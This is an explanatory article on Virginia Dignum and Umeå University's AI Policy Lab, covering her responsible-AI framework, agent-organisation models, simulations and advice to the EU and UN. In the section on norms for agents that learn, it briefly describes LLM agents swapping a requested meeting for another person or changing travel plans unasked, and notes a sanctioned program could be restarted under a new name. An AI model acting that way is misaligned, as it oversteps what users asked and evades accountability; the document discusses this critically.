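# Virginia Dignum and the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University

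## The lab, its director and the idea of responsible AI

The AI Policy Lab is a research centre at Umeå University in northern Sweden. Its staff study how laws, rules and institutions can govern artificial intelligence (AI), and they advise public bodies on the subject. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist and the university's professor of responsible artificial intelligence, has led the lab since it started in January 2024. Responsible AI is her name for the view that the people and organisations who build and use AI must answer for it, from design to use. This view is the lab's central idea, and she worked it out earlier, first at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and then in an older research group at Umeå.

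### The lab and its staff

Umeå University (2024) announced the lab on 18 January 2024, when the EU was close to adopting its AI Act, a law that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Dignum said that AI policies change a society and that changes in that society should in turn reshape the policies. She also promised practical services, including training for policymakers and advice on complying with regulations. The lab officially opened in new premises on the campus on 18 June, according to Umeå University's *Opening of the AI Policy Lab* (2024).

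The lab belongs to the Department of Computing Science. Umeå University said when the lab started that researchers from other faculties could join on short fellowships and work alongside its permanent staff. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private Swedish research funder, pays part of the lab's costs. Dignum holds one of the foundation's Wallenberg Scholar grants, and her staff page, Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum*, lists her as senior adviser on AI policy to the Wallenberg foundations. Her advisory role is relevant to anyone reading the lab's policy papers, because the same group of foundations helps fund the lab.

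The lab's job adverts give a fair idea of what its staff do. In early 2025 the lab sought a scientist to study how AI systems could give more influence to their users, to workers and to the people whose data they process. Umeå University's *Staff scientist position with a focus on democratic and power-equitable AI* required a doctorate in computing science or AI and some experience analysing power relations, an unusual combination for a computing department. The university's *Project coordinator, AI Policy Lab*, with a December 2025 deadline, offered a full-time post managing budgets, EU research funding and events. Both posts were permanent, so the university probably expects the lab to outlast any single grant. The lab's researchers in 2025 included the staff scientists Tatjana Titareva and Petter Ericson, and Jason Tucker, an associate professor who works on AI and global health and also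 holds a post at Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies.

Much of the lab's own writing appears in its AI Policy Exchange Forum (AIPEX), where the contributions are quite varied. Umeå University's *The AI Policy Exchange Forum (AIPEX)* (2025) introduced a piece by Elin Kvist, a sociologist and lab fellow, on whether generative AI will make university teachers obsolete. AI Policy Lab (2025) used the same imprint for a 14-page submission to the UN, which Lund University's catalogue files under popular science. AIPEX papers mostly offer argument and advice, and they need to be read differently from the group's journal and conference papers.

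### The network with Mila and the Roadmap

The lab's main partner abroad is Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute in Montreal. On 14 and 15 November 2024 the two held a summit on AI policy research in Stockholm. Participants presented their current projects and said where they needed help, a format meant to stop groups from duplicating each other's work. Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance who attended, reported in *How do we foster inclusive and collaborative AI policy research* that the biggest gap participants identified was between researchers and policymakers, because meetings on AI policy too often leave legislators out. The remedies they discussed included placing AI researchers inside governments and teaching scientists to write short policy briefs. Alayande also reported that some researchers fear losing their neutrality if they work closely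 with governments.

The summit's main product was *Roadmap for AI Policy Research* (Dignum, Régis and colleagues, 2025), a ten-page agenda with thirty named authors. The Roadmap calls for research that would give AI policy a firmer base of evidence, which it defines broadly to include data-driven studies, theoretical insights and arguments from fundamental rights. The broad definition makes sense because no dataset can settle whether a government may use face recognition at a demonstration, but it also makes it harder to say when a policy lacks evidence. The Roadmap is based on consultation among experts and sets out a programme of work, with no new findings about how AI affects people.

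Dignum presented the AI policy research roadmap by video from Bangkok on 26 June 2025, at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. The transcript appears in Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The guiding principles she listed were the welfare of people and the planet, transparent and accountable AI, participation by a wider range of people with the skills to take part, ethical conduct in research and governance, and economic growth whose gains are shared fairly.

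Dignum's research priorities were methods for defining and measuring the benefits of AI as well as its risks, governance across borders, foresight that lets regulators act before harm occurs, and policies fitted to particular sectors. She also wanted affected people to have more than a token part in the research. To carry this out, the Roadmap's supporters planned fellowships, exchanges of staff and students, policy briefs and a yearly summit.

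In the same session, Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who joined online, said a single worldwide structure for governing AI would be a mistake because powerful interests would probably capture it. She noted that many of those pressing for uniform rules come from the country that already holds much of that power. Anne Flanagan, a former EU policymaker, preferred rules that differ between regions but work together. The organisers had built the session around a similar aim. The first question listed in the Internet Governance Forum's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) was how research can support global cooperation while respecting regional differences.

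At that forum the partners also launched a standing body, the Global AI Policy Research Network (GlobAIpol), chaired by Isadora Hellegren of Mila. The next summit took place in Delft from 12 to 14 November 2025. Its first full day covered the stories people tell about AI, including those about national sovereignty and safety, and its second covered "moving beyond high-level principles" (Mondai, *Global AI Policy Research Summit 2025 Delft*, 2025). In January 2026 Dignum spoke in Montreal at what Mila (2026) called its first AI Policy Conference, which was separate from the network's summits. Mila's policy fellowship, one of the two programmes Dignum had presented as part of the Roadmap's work, ended in 2026, according to Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications*. The lab was still planning summits in December 2025, when it sought a coordinator to help organise them.

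### From Lisbon to Umeå

Dignum grew up in Portugal and has worked with AI since the 1980s. Her first job, in 1986, was to develop a system that helped to plan subsidised housing in Lisbon. The system once recommended a house to a family when other people already lived there. She told this story in the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Leading the way for ethical AI* and concluded that an AI system is only as good as its data. The case is useful because it shows that an ordinary clerical error could cause a family trouble even without a powerful AI system.

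She then built expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and lived in the Netherlands, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Australia. She received her doctorate from Utrecht University in 2004 for OperA, a formal model of organisations whose members are software agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. She continued this work at Delft, in the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. In 2006 she won a Veni grant, a Dutch award for early-career researchers, to work on similar frameworks. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence made her a fellow in 2018, the year she moved to Umeå.

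At Umeå University, Dignum led a research group in responsible AI whose projects go back to 2019, five years before the lab. According to the university's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the group studies which moral and legal values a system should respect and how to write maintainable code that respects them. Dignum also directed WASP-HS, the humanities and society branch of a large Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems that Wallenberg foundations fund. Umeå's TAIGA centre connects AI researchers across the university's faculties. From 2020 to 2023, her group took part in HumanE-AI-Net, an EU network for research on AI that works together with people. TAILOR, another EU network, brought European laboratories together to make AI trustworthy by combining machine learning, optimisation and reasoning. Over the same years, Dignum sat on expert panels for the EU, UNESCO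 and the UN, and she later wrote *The AI Paradox* for general readers.

### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Dignum set out her framework in two publications that predate the lab. In 2018, while still at Delft, she wrote *Ethics in artificial intelligence*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Her book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2019. In it, she treats an AI system as an artefact, something people make for a purpose and must answer for, however much it decides by itself.

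Dignum's idea of responsible AI centres on three requirements, accountability, responsibility and transparency, which she shortens to ART. Accountability means that a system can explain and justify its decisions to its users and to others the decisions affect. The explanation must be based on how the system actually decides and include the values and social norms behind the decision. (A norm is a rule about what someone in a given role must, may or must not do.) Responsibility concerns the people around the system. As more of them contribute to a decision, someone must be able to trace it back to the input data and to the person who acted at each step. Transparency means that outsiders can describe, inspect and reproduce how a system decides and learns, and can find out where its data came from.

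The words overlap in everyday speech, so an example helps to separate them. Suppose a town receives more applications for housing benefit than its caseworkers can handle. It buys software that scores and ranks the applications, and the caseworkers start at the top of the list. A woman in 412th place asks why she is so far down.

Accountability requires the town to give her an answer she can use. It would have to tell her which facts lowered her score, for instance that she applied only last week, and why it thinks waiting time should matter. Telling her only that her score was 0.41 would not be enough. If the software cannot supply the real reasons and the caseworker makes up a plausible one afterwards, the town has not met the requirement.

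Suppose she then finds that the town has her income wrong. Whether anything happens now depends on responsibility. The tax office supplied the figure, a contractor imported it, the town council chose to rely on it and a caseworker accepted the ranking, so each can blame another. Dignum requires the town to decide in advance who checks the data, who may overrule the list and who corrects mistakes. In the Lisbon case, somebody had to be responsible for keeping the register of empty houses up to date.

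Transparency serves people who examine the whole list rather than one applicant's place in it. An auditor should be able to run last month's applications through the software again and get the same order, and to find out what data the developers trained it on. If they used caseworkers' past decisions, and those caseworkers had turned away applicants from one district more often than others with the same needs, the software may have learned to do the same. An applicant could not discover that from an explanation of her own score, and publishing the code would not be enough to reveal it, because the pattern comes from the data.

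Dignum also distinguishes three places where ethics can enter the work. Ethics in design covers the methods people use to assess a system's consequences while planning and building it. The town would practise it by consulting claimants before buying the software. Ethics by design means building ethical reasoning or limits into the system's own behaviour, such as a rule that nobody facing eviction within a week can drop below the first fifty places. Ethics for designers, which the 2018 introduction calls ethics for design, consists of the codes of conduct, standards and certification that bind the people who develop and use AI. A professional code might oblige the contractor's programmer to report the skewed training data even if her employer would prefer silence. A firm can do one of these well and neglect the others. For example, it might hard-code a safeguard that helps little because nobody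 asked claimants what they needed protection from.

Dignum's "question zero", which comes before all this, is whether AI is the best option. The town might do better to hire four more caseworkers. Her argument for the framework is moral and practical, and neither publication tests whether organisations that adopt it make fewer mistakes or treat people more fairly.

### When values conflict

Critics find principles of this kind too general to settle hard cases. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made this criticism of AI ethics as a whole in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argued that people can agree on a word like fairness because it doesn't resolve their political disagreements, which return when someone has to apply it. He added that AI developers lack the shared professional duties and legal accountability that make principles effective in medicine.

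The benefit office shows how serious the problem is. Let the software score each applicant from 0 to 1 on waiting time and on urgency, and combine the two with a weight *w*:

score = *w* × waiting + (1 − *w*) × urgency

A family that has waited fourteen months in a cramped flat gets 0.9 for waiting and 0.3 for urgency. A man who applied last week and will lose his home in ten days gets 0.1 and 0.8. The family's total is 0.3 + 0.6*w* and the man's is 0.8 − 0.7*w*, so the family comes first whenever *w* is above about 0.38. Either order is arguably fair. With *w* at either 0.2 or 0.6, the town could explain its ranking, name the people in charge and open everything to auditors, so the three principles don't determine which value it should use.

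Dignum does not claim that they do. She argues that people make such choices anyway, often without noticing, and that they must make them explicit and record them. The book adopts a method called Design for Values, which starts with a value, derives a norm that interprets it, and then turns the norm into a technical requirement. For the town, the value is fairness, the norm might be that imminent eviction outweighs a long wait, and the requirement is a *w* of 0.2. The record would show each step, the reasons for it and who approved it. A claimant, a court or the next council could then challenge the norm itself, rather than face a number that a programmer had picked without recording why. Dignum put the same demand to the Internet Governance Forum when she asked who makes the choice, which values they consider and how they rank them.

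This is a real gain, but it answers only part of the objection, because a town can document a bad choice perfectly. The record also helps only if somebody has the right to see it and the power to change the decision, and Dignum's own description of the industry gives reason to doubt that anybody does. She told the forum that the monopolies that determine how people use AI are largely outside democratic control. A company in that position could write down its values and carry on as before. She seems to accept this, since she also said that the change she wants is political, not technical. Her answer to the critics therefore depends on law and institutions that the ART principles cannot provide by themselves.

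It is also difficult to decide how detailed such law should be. Eltjo Poort, a vice president at the IT consultancy CGI, said in a session recorded by Digital Watch that policy should stay at the level of principles, because technical thresholds, such as the AI Act's count of computing operations, are hard to maintain as the technology changes. He also asked for practical guardrails so that companies need not keep wondering whether they are breaking the law, and acknowledged that the two requests look paradoxical. Five months later at Delft, Mondai's programme included a workshop on whether AI principles should be universal guidelines or separate policies for each field.

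## Research by formal model, simulation and expert judgement

Long before she advised governments, Dignum studied how exact a rule should be. Her early research concerned rules for software agents, which must be more precise than rules for people because a simple program cannot ask what a vague instruction means. Most of her best-known research predates the AI Policy Lab. She did much of it with Frank Dignum, a computer scientist who co-supervised her doctoral thesis and later also worked at Umeå.

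### OperA

Dignum's thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004), presents OperA, a model of agent organisations that addresses how to get reliable results from agents with goals of their own. In an open system, strangers may have written the agents' code. The designer can't look inside the agents or correct them directly. Dignum, Dignum and Meyer (2004) explained in *An Agent-Mediated Approach to the Support of Knowledge Sharing in Organizations* that the designer can get the intended behaviour only through norms, rules and sanctions.

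OperA describes the organisation separately from its members. An organisational model lists the roles, what each role must achieve, the norms that apply to it and the order in which the main events should happen. A social model records which agent has taken which role. Each agent signs a social contract, much like an employment contract, and can negotiate some of its terms. An interaction model contains the agreements that agents make with each other about particular tasks.

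Take an academic conference. The organisational model has a chair, authors and reviewers, and it says that a reviewer must report on each assigned paper by 1 May. An agent that applies to be a reviewer might negotiate a social contract for four papers instead of six. It could then agree with the chair, in an interaction contract, to send a first opinion on one difficult paper a week early. In a simplified version of the logic behind OperA, the main rule and its sanction look like this:

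O(reviewer: report < 1 May)

if violated: O(chair: reassign paper) and F(reviewer: join next committee)

Here O means "must", F means "must not" and < means "before". If the report arrives before 1 May, the reviewer has met its obligation. If 1 May comes first, the reviewer has violated the norm, the chair must find another reviewer, and the late reviewer loses its place on next year's committee. A reviewer can still be late, but the logic defines how the organisation responds, whether the reviewer is a person or a program.

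A designer can use a model like this to find mistakes in the rules before anyone has to follow them. Suppose another norm forbids reviewing a colleague's paper, and the chair's software assigns papers at random. The designer can prove that some reviewers will be unable to obey both norms. But no proof will show that reviewers will meet the deadline. If a report takes eight hours, and a reviewer would give up twenty hours to avoid the ban, a purely self-interested reviewer will write it only if the chair enforces the ban more than 40% of the time. The designer has to observe real reviewers to find out such things.

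Dignum and her two co-authors also used OperA at a large Dutch insurance company, which wanted specialists in different business units to share what they knew. The company had set up an online repository in a project that began in 2001. After about a year, a survey found that the specialists valued their face-to-face workshops but hardly used the repository. They preferred to decide case by case whom to help and on what terms. The team then used OperA to design an exchange in which a person seeking knowledge and a person who has it negotiate a contract. The survey gives a good reason for trying this, but it covered only the earlier repository, so it is not evidence that OperA helped. Dignum and her co-authors acknowledge in the paper that too few applications existed to show that agents improved knowledge management.

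### The glass box

Dignum's group at Umeå applied the same idea, that rules can sit outside an agent, to AI systems in general. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposed setting explicit limits on a system's inputs and outputs. An auditor can check whether the system stays within those limits without examining its internal workings, which is useful because a full explanation may be technically infeasible, cost too much, expose trade secrets or reveal private data.

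The method has two stages. In the first, developers and the people the system affects turn values into norms and norms into requirements, as in Design for Values, but every requirement must concern the system's inputs or outputs. In the second, an auditor observes the system and checks it against those requirements, using formal verification, simulation or monitoring.

The paper's example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages. Fairness there could mean a reasonable deal between bank and customer, equal treatment of similar customers, or no sudden changes of policy. For the first meaning, the bank might adopt a norm of granting a mortgage whenever the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. For privacy, it might collect only the information that customers already give the tax agency. The privacy norm leads to a requirement on the system's inputs, and the 30%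 norm leads to a requirement on its outputs. If a woman earns $4,000 a month and the payments would be $1,100, or 27.5%, the auditor knows that a refusal breaks the 30% norm. If the payments would be $1,300, or 32.5%, the bank can lend or refuse without breaking it.

For equal treatment, the paper suggests that customers in the same five-year age bracket should get the same decision if their monthly incomes differ by no more than $100 and their loans by no more than $5,000. This norm could force a bank to lend to poorer and poorer applicants. If a loan's payments are $1,000 a month, an applicant earning $3,400 a month must get it under the 30% norm. For a second applicant earning $3,310, the payments are just over 30% of income, but he must also get the loan because his income is within $100 of the first applicant's. A third earning $3,220 must then get it too, and so on until the next applicant's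 income is more than $100 lower. The paper offers its norms only as illustrations, and a real bank would have to redraft this one. Still, a critic can find the mistake because the norm is written down, whereas the same mistake inside a neural network could go unnoticed for years.

It is also hard to decide how strict the box's limits should be. A rule that caps mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate allows 6% when that rate is 4%, but no interest when it is zero. A cap two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids this problem, but Aler Tubella and colleagues thought it might be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Some rules also take more work to check than others. An auditor can check the 30% norm one customer at a time, but checking equal treatment means deciding which customers are similar and then comparing each decision with all the earlier ones.

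A glass box can therefore show that the decisions an auditor observed stayed within the agreed limits, but not that the limits were right or how the system reached a decision. This falls short of Dignum's own ART principles, which require an explanation drawn from how the system decides. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that its refusal met every norm, and she would still not know why it refused her. The 2019 paper was also a sketch that left working implementations and a formal language for the requirements to later research.

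Theodorou and Dignum made a more political version of the argument in *Towards ethical and socio-legal governance in AI* (2020), a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They called for concrete policies that fit existing moral, legal and cultural values, at a time when organisations had already published many high-level guidelines on AI ethics. The legal part matters because a bank that chooses its own norms and checks its own compliance can set the limits of its glass box as loosely as it likes. For this reason, the 2019 paper also recommended standards and legislation to back the technical checks.

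### Norms for agents that learn

Many of today's agents run on large language models, which learn their behaviour from vast amounts of text. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue that the developers of these agents have neglected decades of research on explicit goals, roles and norms. They admit that their own field communicated this research poorly. Outside their group, Boer and Sileno (2018) also found that surprisingly little of it has reached these newer agents, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, a chapter they later revised.

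The Dignums' main complaint is unpredictability. An assistant may book sensible flights for one conference, but for the next it may fly the traveller home on the morning of the last day because that ticket is on sale. If the person the user wants to meet is busy, it may arrange a meeting with somebody else who is free. The Dignums consider a wrong action worse than no action, because other agents may act on it before the user notices, and somebody then has to work out which steps to undo.

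They would put a traditional agent in charge and give the language model limited jobs within it. The traditional agent would store the goal explicitly, for example a meeting with Dr Berg next week. The language model would write the emails and search the calendars. If it returned an appointment with Dr Holm, the traditional agent would reject it and ask the user what to do.

Whether norms written for programmed agents can also bind learned ones is a harder question. OperA gives some reason to think they can, because Dignum designed it for agents whose inner workings the organisation does not know. For example, a conference website can refuse a late report regardless of who or what wrote it. *Institutional AI* (2026), which applies this tradition to the safety of advanced AI, likewise argues that agents coordinate well only when institutions operate independently of how each agent works. One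 of its precedents is AMELI, a program that mediates between agents and penalises those that break the rules, whether or not they understand the rules.

However, the website can check only simple things, such as whether a report arrived on time. Whether the reviewer read the paper will be hard to check, and a language model can produce a plausible report in seconds. Sanctions may also be less effective when the reviewer is a program. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, expect rational agents to put more effort into tasks they must account for, to avoid sanctions. But a ban from next year's committee has little effect on a program if its owner can restart it under another name. The conference would have to penalise the owner instead, which fits Dignum's view that people must answer for AI.

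Dignum and Dignum also raise the difficulty that a good agent sometimes ought to break a norm. Most people accept that a man may speed if his partner is about to give birth. A secretary may reasonably bring coffee to a meeting when the boss asks, but refuse to deliver it to the boss's home. The Dignums argue that language models learn such exceptions badly, because justified violations are rare and varied and because most of the training data come from Western societies. Their evidence is thin. They report that ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about fat people but told one about tall people, a distinction many people would defend. Today's models can also explain why the driver may speed, so the question is whether they act reliably on what they can explain. Hand-written norms aren't obviously better, because the people who write them can't list every exception in advance.

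External rules can probably constrain learned agents where software controls the action and can recognise a breach, as with deadlines, spending limits or access to files. They are much less effective where obeying the rule takes judgement. The Dignums' combined design is a sensible way to get more control through software, but their paper offers only an argument for it, with no experiment comparing it with a language model working alone.

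### ASSOCC and the simulated town

Researchers use formal models to specify what agents should do, and simulations to explore what happens when many agents pursue their own needs at once. In spring 2020 Frank Dignum led a team of fourteen, including Virginia Dignum, that built ASSOCC, a simulation for studying policies against COVID-19. They described it in *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic* (Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues, 2020).

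Standard epidemic models divide a population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered people, and move people between these groups at set rates. A modeller represents a school closure by lowering the infection rate. The team pointed out that this can be inaccurate if parents respond to the closure by leaving their children with grandparents or sharing childcare with other families, which creates new routes for the virus.

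ASSOCC therefore starts from behaviour. Each simulated person has five needs: safety, belonging, self-esteem, autonomy and survival. Each need works like a tank that slowly drains until the person refills it, and people tend to choose actions that refill important needs that are running low. Shopping for food makes a household safer from hunger but exposes the shopper to infection. A lockdown drains autonomy, so some people may eventually break it, although their wish to follow the rules makes this less likely. The simulated people also work, spend money and pay taxes, so the team can track a policy's health and economic effects together.

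In one scenario, a town of about 330 people closed its schools after the first detected infection, and one adult in each affected family worked from home. Over 40 runs, the team compared this with other arrangements, including parents working from home while schools stayed open. It reported peaks of around 210 and 215 infections and totals of 80 and 78 deaths, and called the differences insignificant. Yet it concluded that closing schools increased the spread, which is more than those figures support.

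The simulation's explanation is more useful than its totals. Simulated parents who had stayed at home all week felt lonely, so they went to the shops at the weekend and mixed with people from outside their usual circles. The team could trace each step, and a government could use this explanation to ask whether a school closure needs other restrictions or safer ways for people to meet. A simulation like this can show that a side effect is possible and how it might arise.

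The simulation can't show how large the effect would be in a real town. About 80 deaths among 330 people is nearly a quarter of the population, many times the share that COVID-19 killed in any country. The modellers also chose how fast each need builds up, and if loneliness had built up more slowly, the simulated people would have made fewer shopping trips. Dignum and colleagues said that ASSOCC deliberately avoids detailed predictions and should complement specialised epidemic and economic models. They hoped this would stop politicians from blaming a model for their own choices.

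The second scenario was a lockdown that began with the first infection, much earlier than in reality. Infections stayed low and hardly anyone died. Non-essential shops survived even without state support, but only because the modellers let them postpone rent and loan payments. The team acknowledged that the shops would otherwise have quickly gone bankrupt. The simulation also left out online shopping. When the government paid the wages of these shops' staff, people's savings rose slightly because they had little to spend money on, while the government's reserves soon ran down. The scenario illustrates the trade-off, but it can't be used to estimate how long a real government could afford to pay.

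The team also noted that governments were considering tracking apps as a way out of lockdown. *Exploring the effectiveness of a COVID-19 contact tracing app* (Almagor and Picascia, 2020) tested that idea with a separate model at the University of Glasgow. In that model, an app reduced infections substantially when there were enough tests or when people with symptoms had priority for them. If neither condition held, widespread use could create so much demand for tests that the app did more harm than good.

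Christian Kammler, one of ASSOCC's authors, later developed a system that lets decision-makers change the norms while a simulation is running. He did this for his doctoral thesis at Umeå, according to Umeå University's *Social simulations will assist in the policymaking process*. Officials can easily try out ideas with such a tool, but they still need to know what the modellers assumed. *The transparency imperative*, a 2025 paper, argues that poor documentation makes it hard to check the quality of policy models before use or evaluate them afterwards.

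### Simulation at the lab

The AI Policy Lab's own researchers have continued this work since 2024. Countries' organ donation policies and results differ widely, and about 15 people die each day in the EU while waiting for an organ. In *Using agent-based social simulations to inform organ donation policymaking* (Tucker, Fabris and Lorig, 2025), Jason Tucker of the lab and two researchers at Malmö University explored what might happen if Sweden adopted Spain's approach. A simulation lets officials try the policy without risk to patients, but its results depend on how well the modellers have guessed what Swedes would do.

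Bertilla Fabris, one of Tucker's co-authors, has since joined the lab. With Mayesha Tasnim of the University of Amsterdam, she wrote *Fairness inside and out*, which the AI Policy Lab published in AIPEX. It outlines a framework for simulating systems in which the public must go through an allocation mechanism, a procedure that decides who gets what. Such a mechanism can connect people to a service or keep them from it.

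The housing-benefit example shows why it helps to simulate the public as well as the software. Suppose 200 of the town's 1,000 eligible residents give up because they can apply only online. They never reach the ranked list, so changing the weight *w* cannot help them, and an auditor who examines only the list will miss them. Modellers could include these residents in a simulation and compare the effects of changing *w* and opening a help desk. The town would still need real data on how many residents give up and why, since otherwise the results would depend on the modellers' guesses.

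### Experts and the Sustainable Development Goals

In 2020 Dignum, the physicist Max Tegmark and eight other researchers used expert judgement to assess how AI might affect the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a question too broad for simulation. The goals cover poverty, health, climate and much else. The researchers judged that AI could help with 134 of the goals' 169 targets and hinder 59, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists. They published their findings in *Nature Communications* as *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020).

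The researchers themselves acted as the experts. For each goal, one or more of them searched for published evidence that AI could help or hinder its targets, and others sometimes added to the search. A colleague who had not taken part then reviewed the reasoning and raised objections, and they discussed the goal until they agreed. One published study was enough to establish a link, but they usually found several. This procedure guards against one person's oversight, but less well against assumptions that all ten researchers shared, because no separate panel repeated the exercise.

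The totals are also a poor measure of how much AI would help or harm anyone. Each target counts once, however large the effect, so minor improvements to ten targets and a disaster in one would give a score of ten to one in AI's favour. The researchers counted links in work published by 2020, before language models came into wide use. Scientists and companies also have more reason to publish an application that works than one that fails, which probably raised the count of 134 more than the count of 59.

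## Advice to the EU, the UN and UNICEF, and what followed

Dignum has given much of her advice to governments through committees. She was one of 52 members of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2018 to 2020, and one of 39 on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which reported in 2024. Readers can't tell from a report with dozens of authors how much any one of them influenced it. She was one of four named authors on a text for UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, so her part in it was probably larger.

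### The EU expert group

The European Commission asked the expert group for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, with seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Dignum's ART principles also include transparency and accountability, but this overlap is weak evidence of her influence. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 sets of AI principles and found transparency in 73.

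In July 2020, after more than 350 organisations had joined a pilot, the group turned the seven requirements into a questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. One question is whether the system has a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. Organisations fill it in themselves and nobody checks their answers, so the list mainly helps teams that already want to find their own mistakes.

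The AI Act refers to the guidelines in its recitals, which explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it but impose no duties. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements and calls them non-binding. For high-risk systems, the Act's articles make some of the same requirements compulsory, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. The articles leave environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes.

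Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and fellow member of the group, criticized the guidelines as soon as they came out. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article for the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he wrote that he and a colleague had been assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" insisted on removing the phrase. The published guidelines use the term "critical concerns" instead. He suspected that companies were using a long debate about ethics to delay legislation, but he also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

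The usual defence of the guidelines is that they prepared the way for law, and the dates partly support this. In June 2019 the same group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals. The Commission drew on the seven requirements in its 2020 white paper on regulating AI and proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so if companies hoped that ethics would replace law, they failed. But Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in July 2019, while seeking the Commission presidency, and the law might have come without the guidelines. Of the three uses Metzinger named, the Act bans only social scoring. It does not apply to military AI, and it has no general ban on systems that people can't understand or control. Metzinger's complaint about the text still looks fair, but his fear that ethics would replace law was too pessimistic.

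### The UN advisory body and its successors

The UN advisory body had a broader job. In slides from January 2024, Dignum listed its tasks as building a scientific consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, helping to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, and strengthening international cooperation. She also asked whether the world needs an international AI agency, and what for. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend creating one yet, but said governments might need an institution with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

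The report instead made seven lighter recommendations: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund for countries that lack resources, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. That same month, governments agreed in the UN's Global Digital Compact to create the panel and the dialogue. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the direct product of the advisory body's recommendation.

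The UN then asked for comments on how the two new bodies should work. In February 2025 the AI Policy Lab replied with *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a panel with a wide range of duties. Six months later governments adopted a four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), which gave the panel much less to do.

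| | What the lab asked for | What the UN adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 35–50 experts | 40 experts |
| Leadership | A chair and vice-chairs | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs |
| Terms | A quarter or half of the members replaced every 2–4 years | Three years, with all the first members starting together |
| Reports | Annual reports, quarterly guides to good practice, thematic studies, forecasts, audits and rapid briefings | One annual summary report, with optional thematic briefs |
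| Advice | Recommendations to policymakers, whether or not they ask | Findings that do not prescribe policy |
| Disputes | A board to examine and resolve them | No such role |
| Dialogue | Yearly summits leading to norms, standards and monitoring | A forum for discussion, with no power to make binding rules |

The UN consulted widely, so the similarities do not show that the lab persuaded anyone. The main difference is that the UN's panel has less power. Under the lab's plan, the panel would have audited safety frameworks and resolved disputes about matters such as algorithmic discrimination and intellectual property. The resolution limits it to reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase quoted in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. Governments wanted to keep policy decisions for themselves, but the limit also makes scientific sense. If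 the panel ruled against a company in a discrimination case, the company could plausibly say that the panel's next report on discrimination was written to defend that ruling.

The lab's list of reports was also unrealistic. Over six years, it would require six annual reports, 24 quarterly guides, at least three thematic studies and at least two forecasts, which makes at least 35 publications before any audits or urgent briefings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years to complete one cycle of assessments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes that the long cycles allow thorough review. The submission also misused the comparison with climate policy when it proposed a yearly summit "modeled after the IPCC", because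 the IPCC assesses research and governments negotiate at separate climate conferences.

The lab's advice on choosing the experts was better. It wanted the UN to publish its criteria and justify each choice, and an independent ethics committee to deal with conflicts of interest. Oweke reports that the resolution did not even specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three of its own bodies. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN chose them. Published reasons would have helped to answer that complaint, but not the American representative's larger objection to ceding any authority over AI to international bodies.

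The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 to serve until February 2029. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

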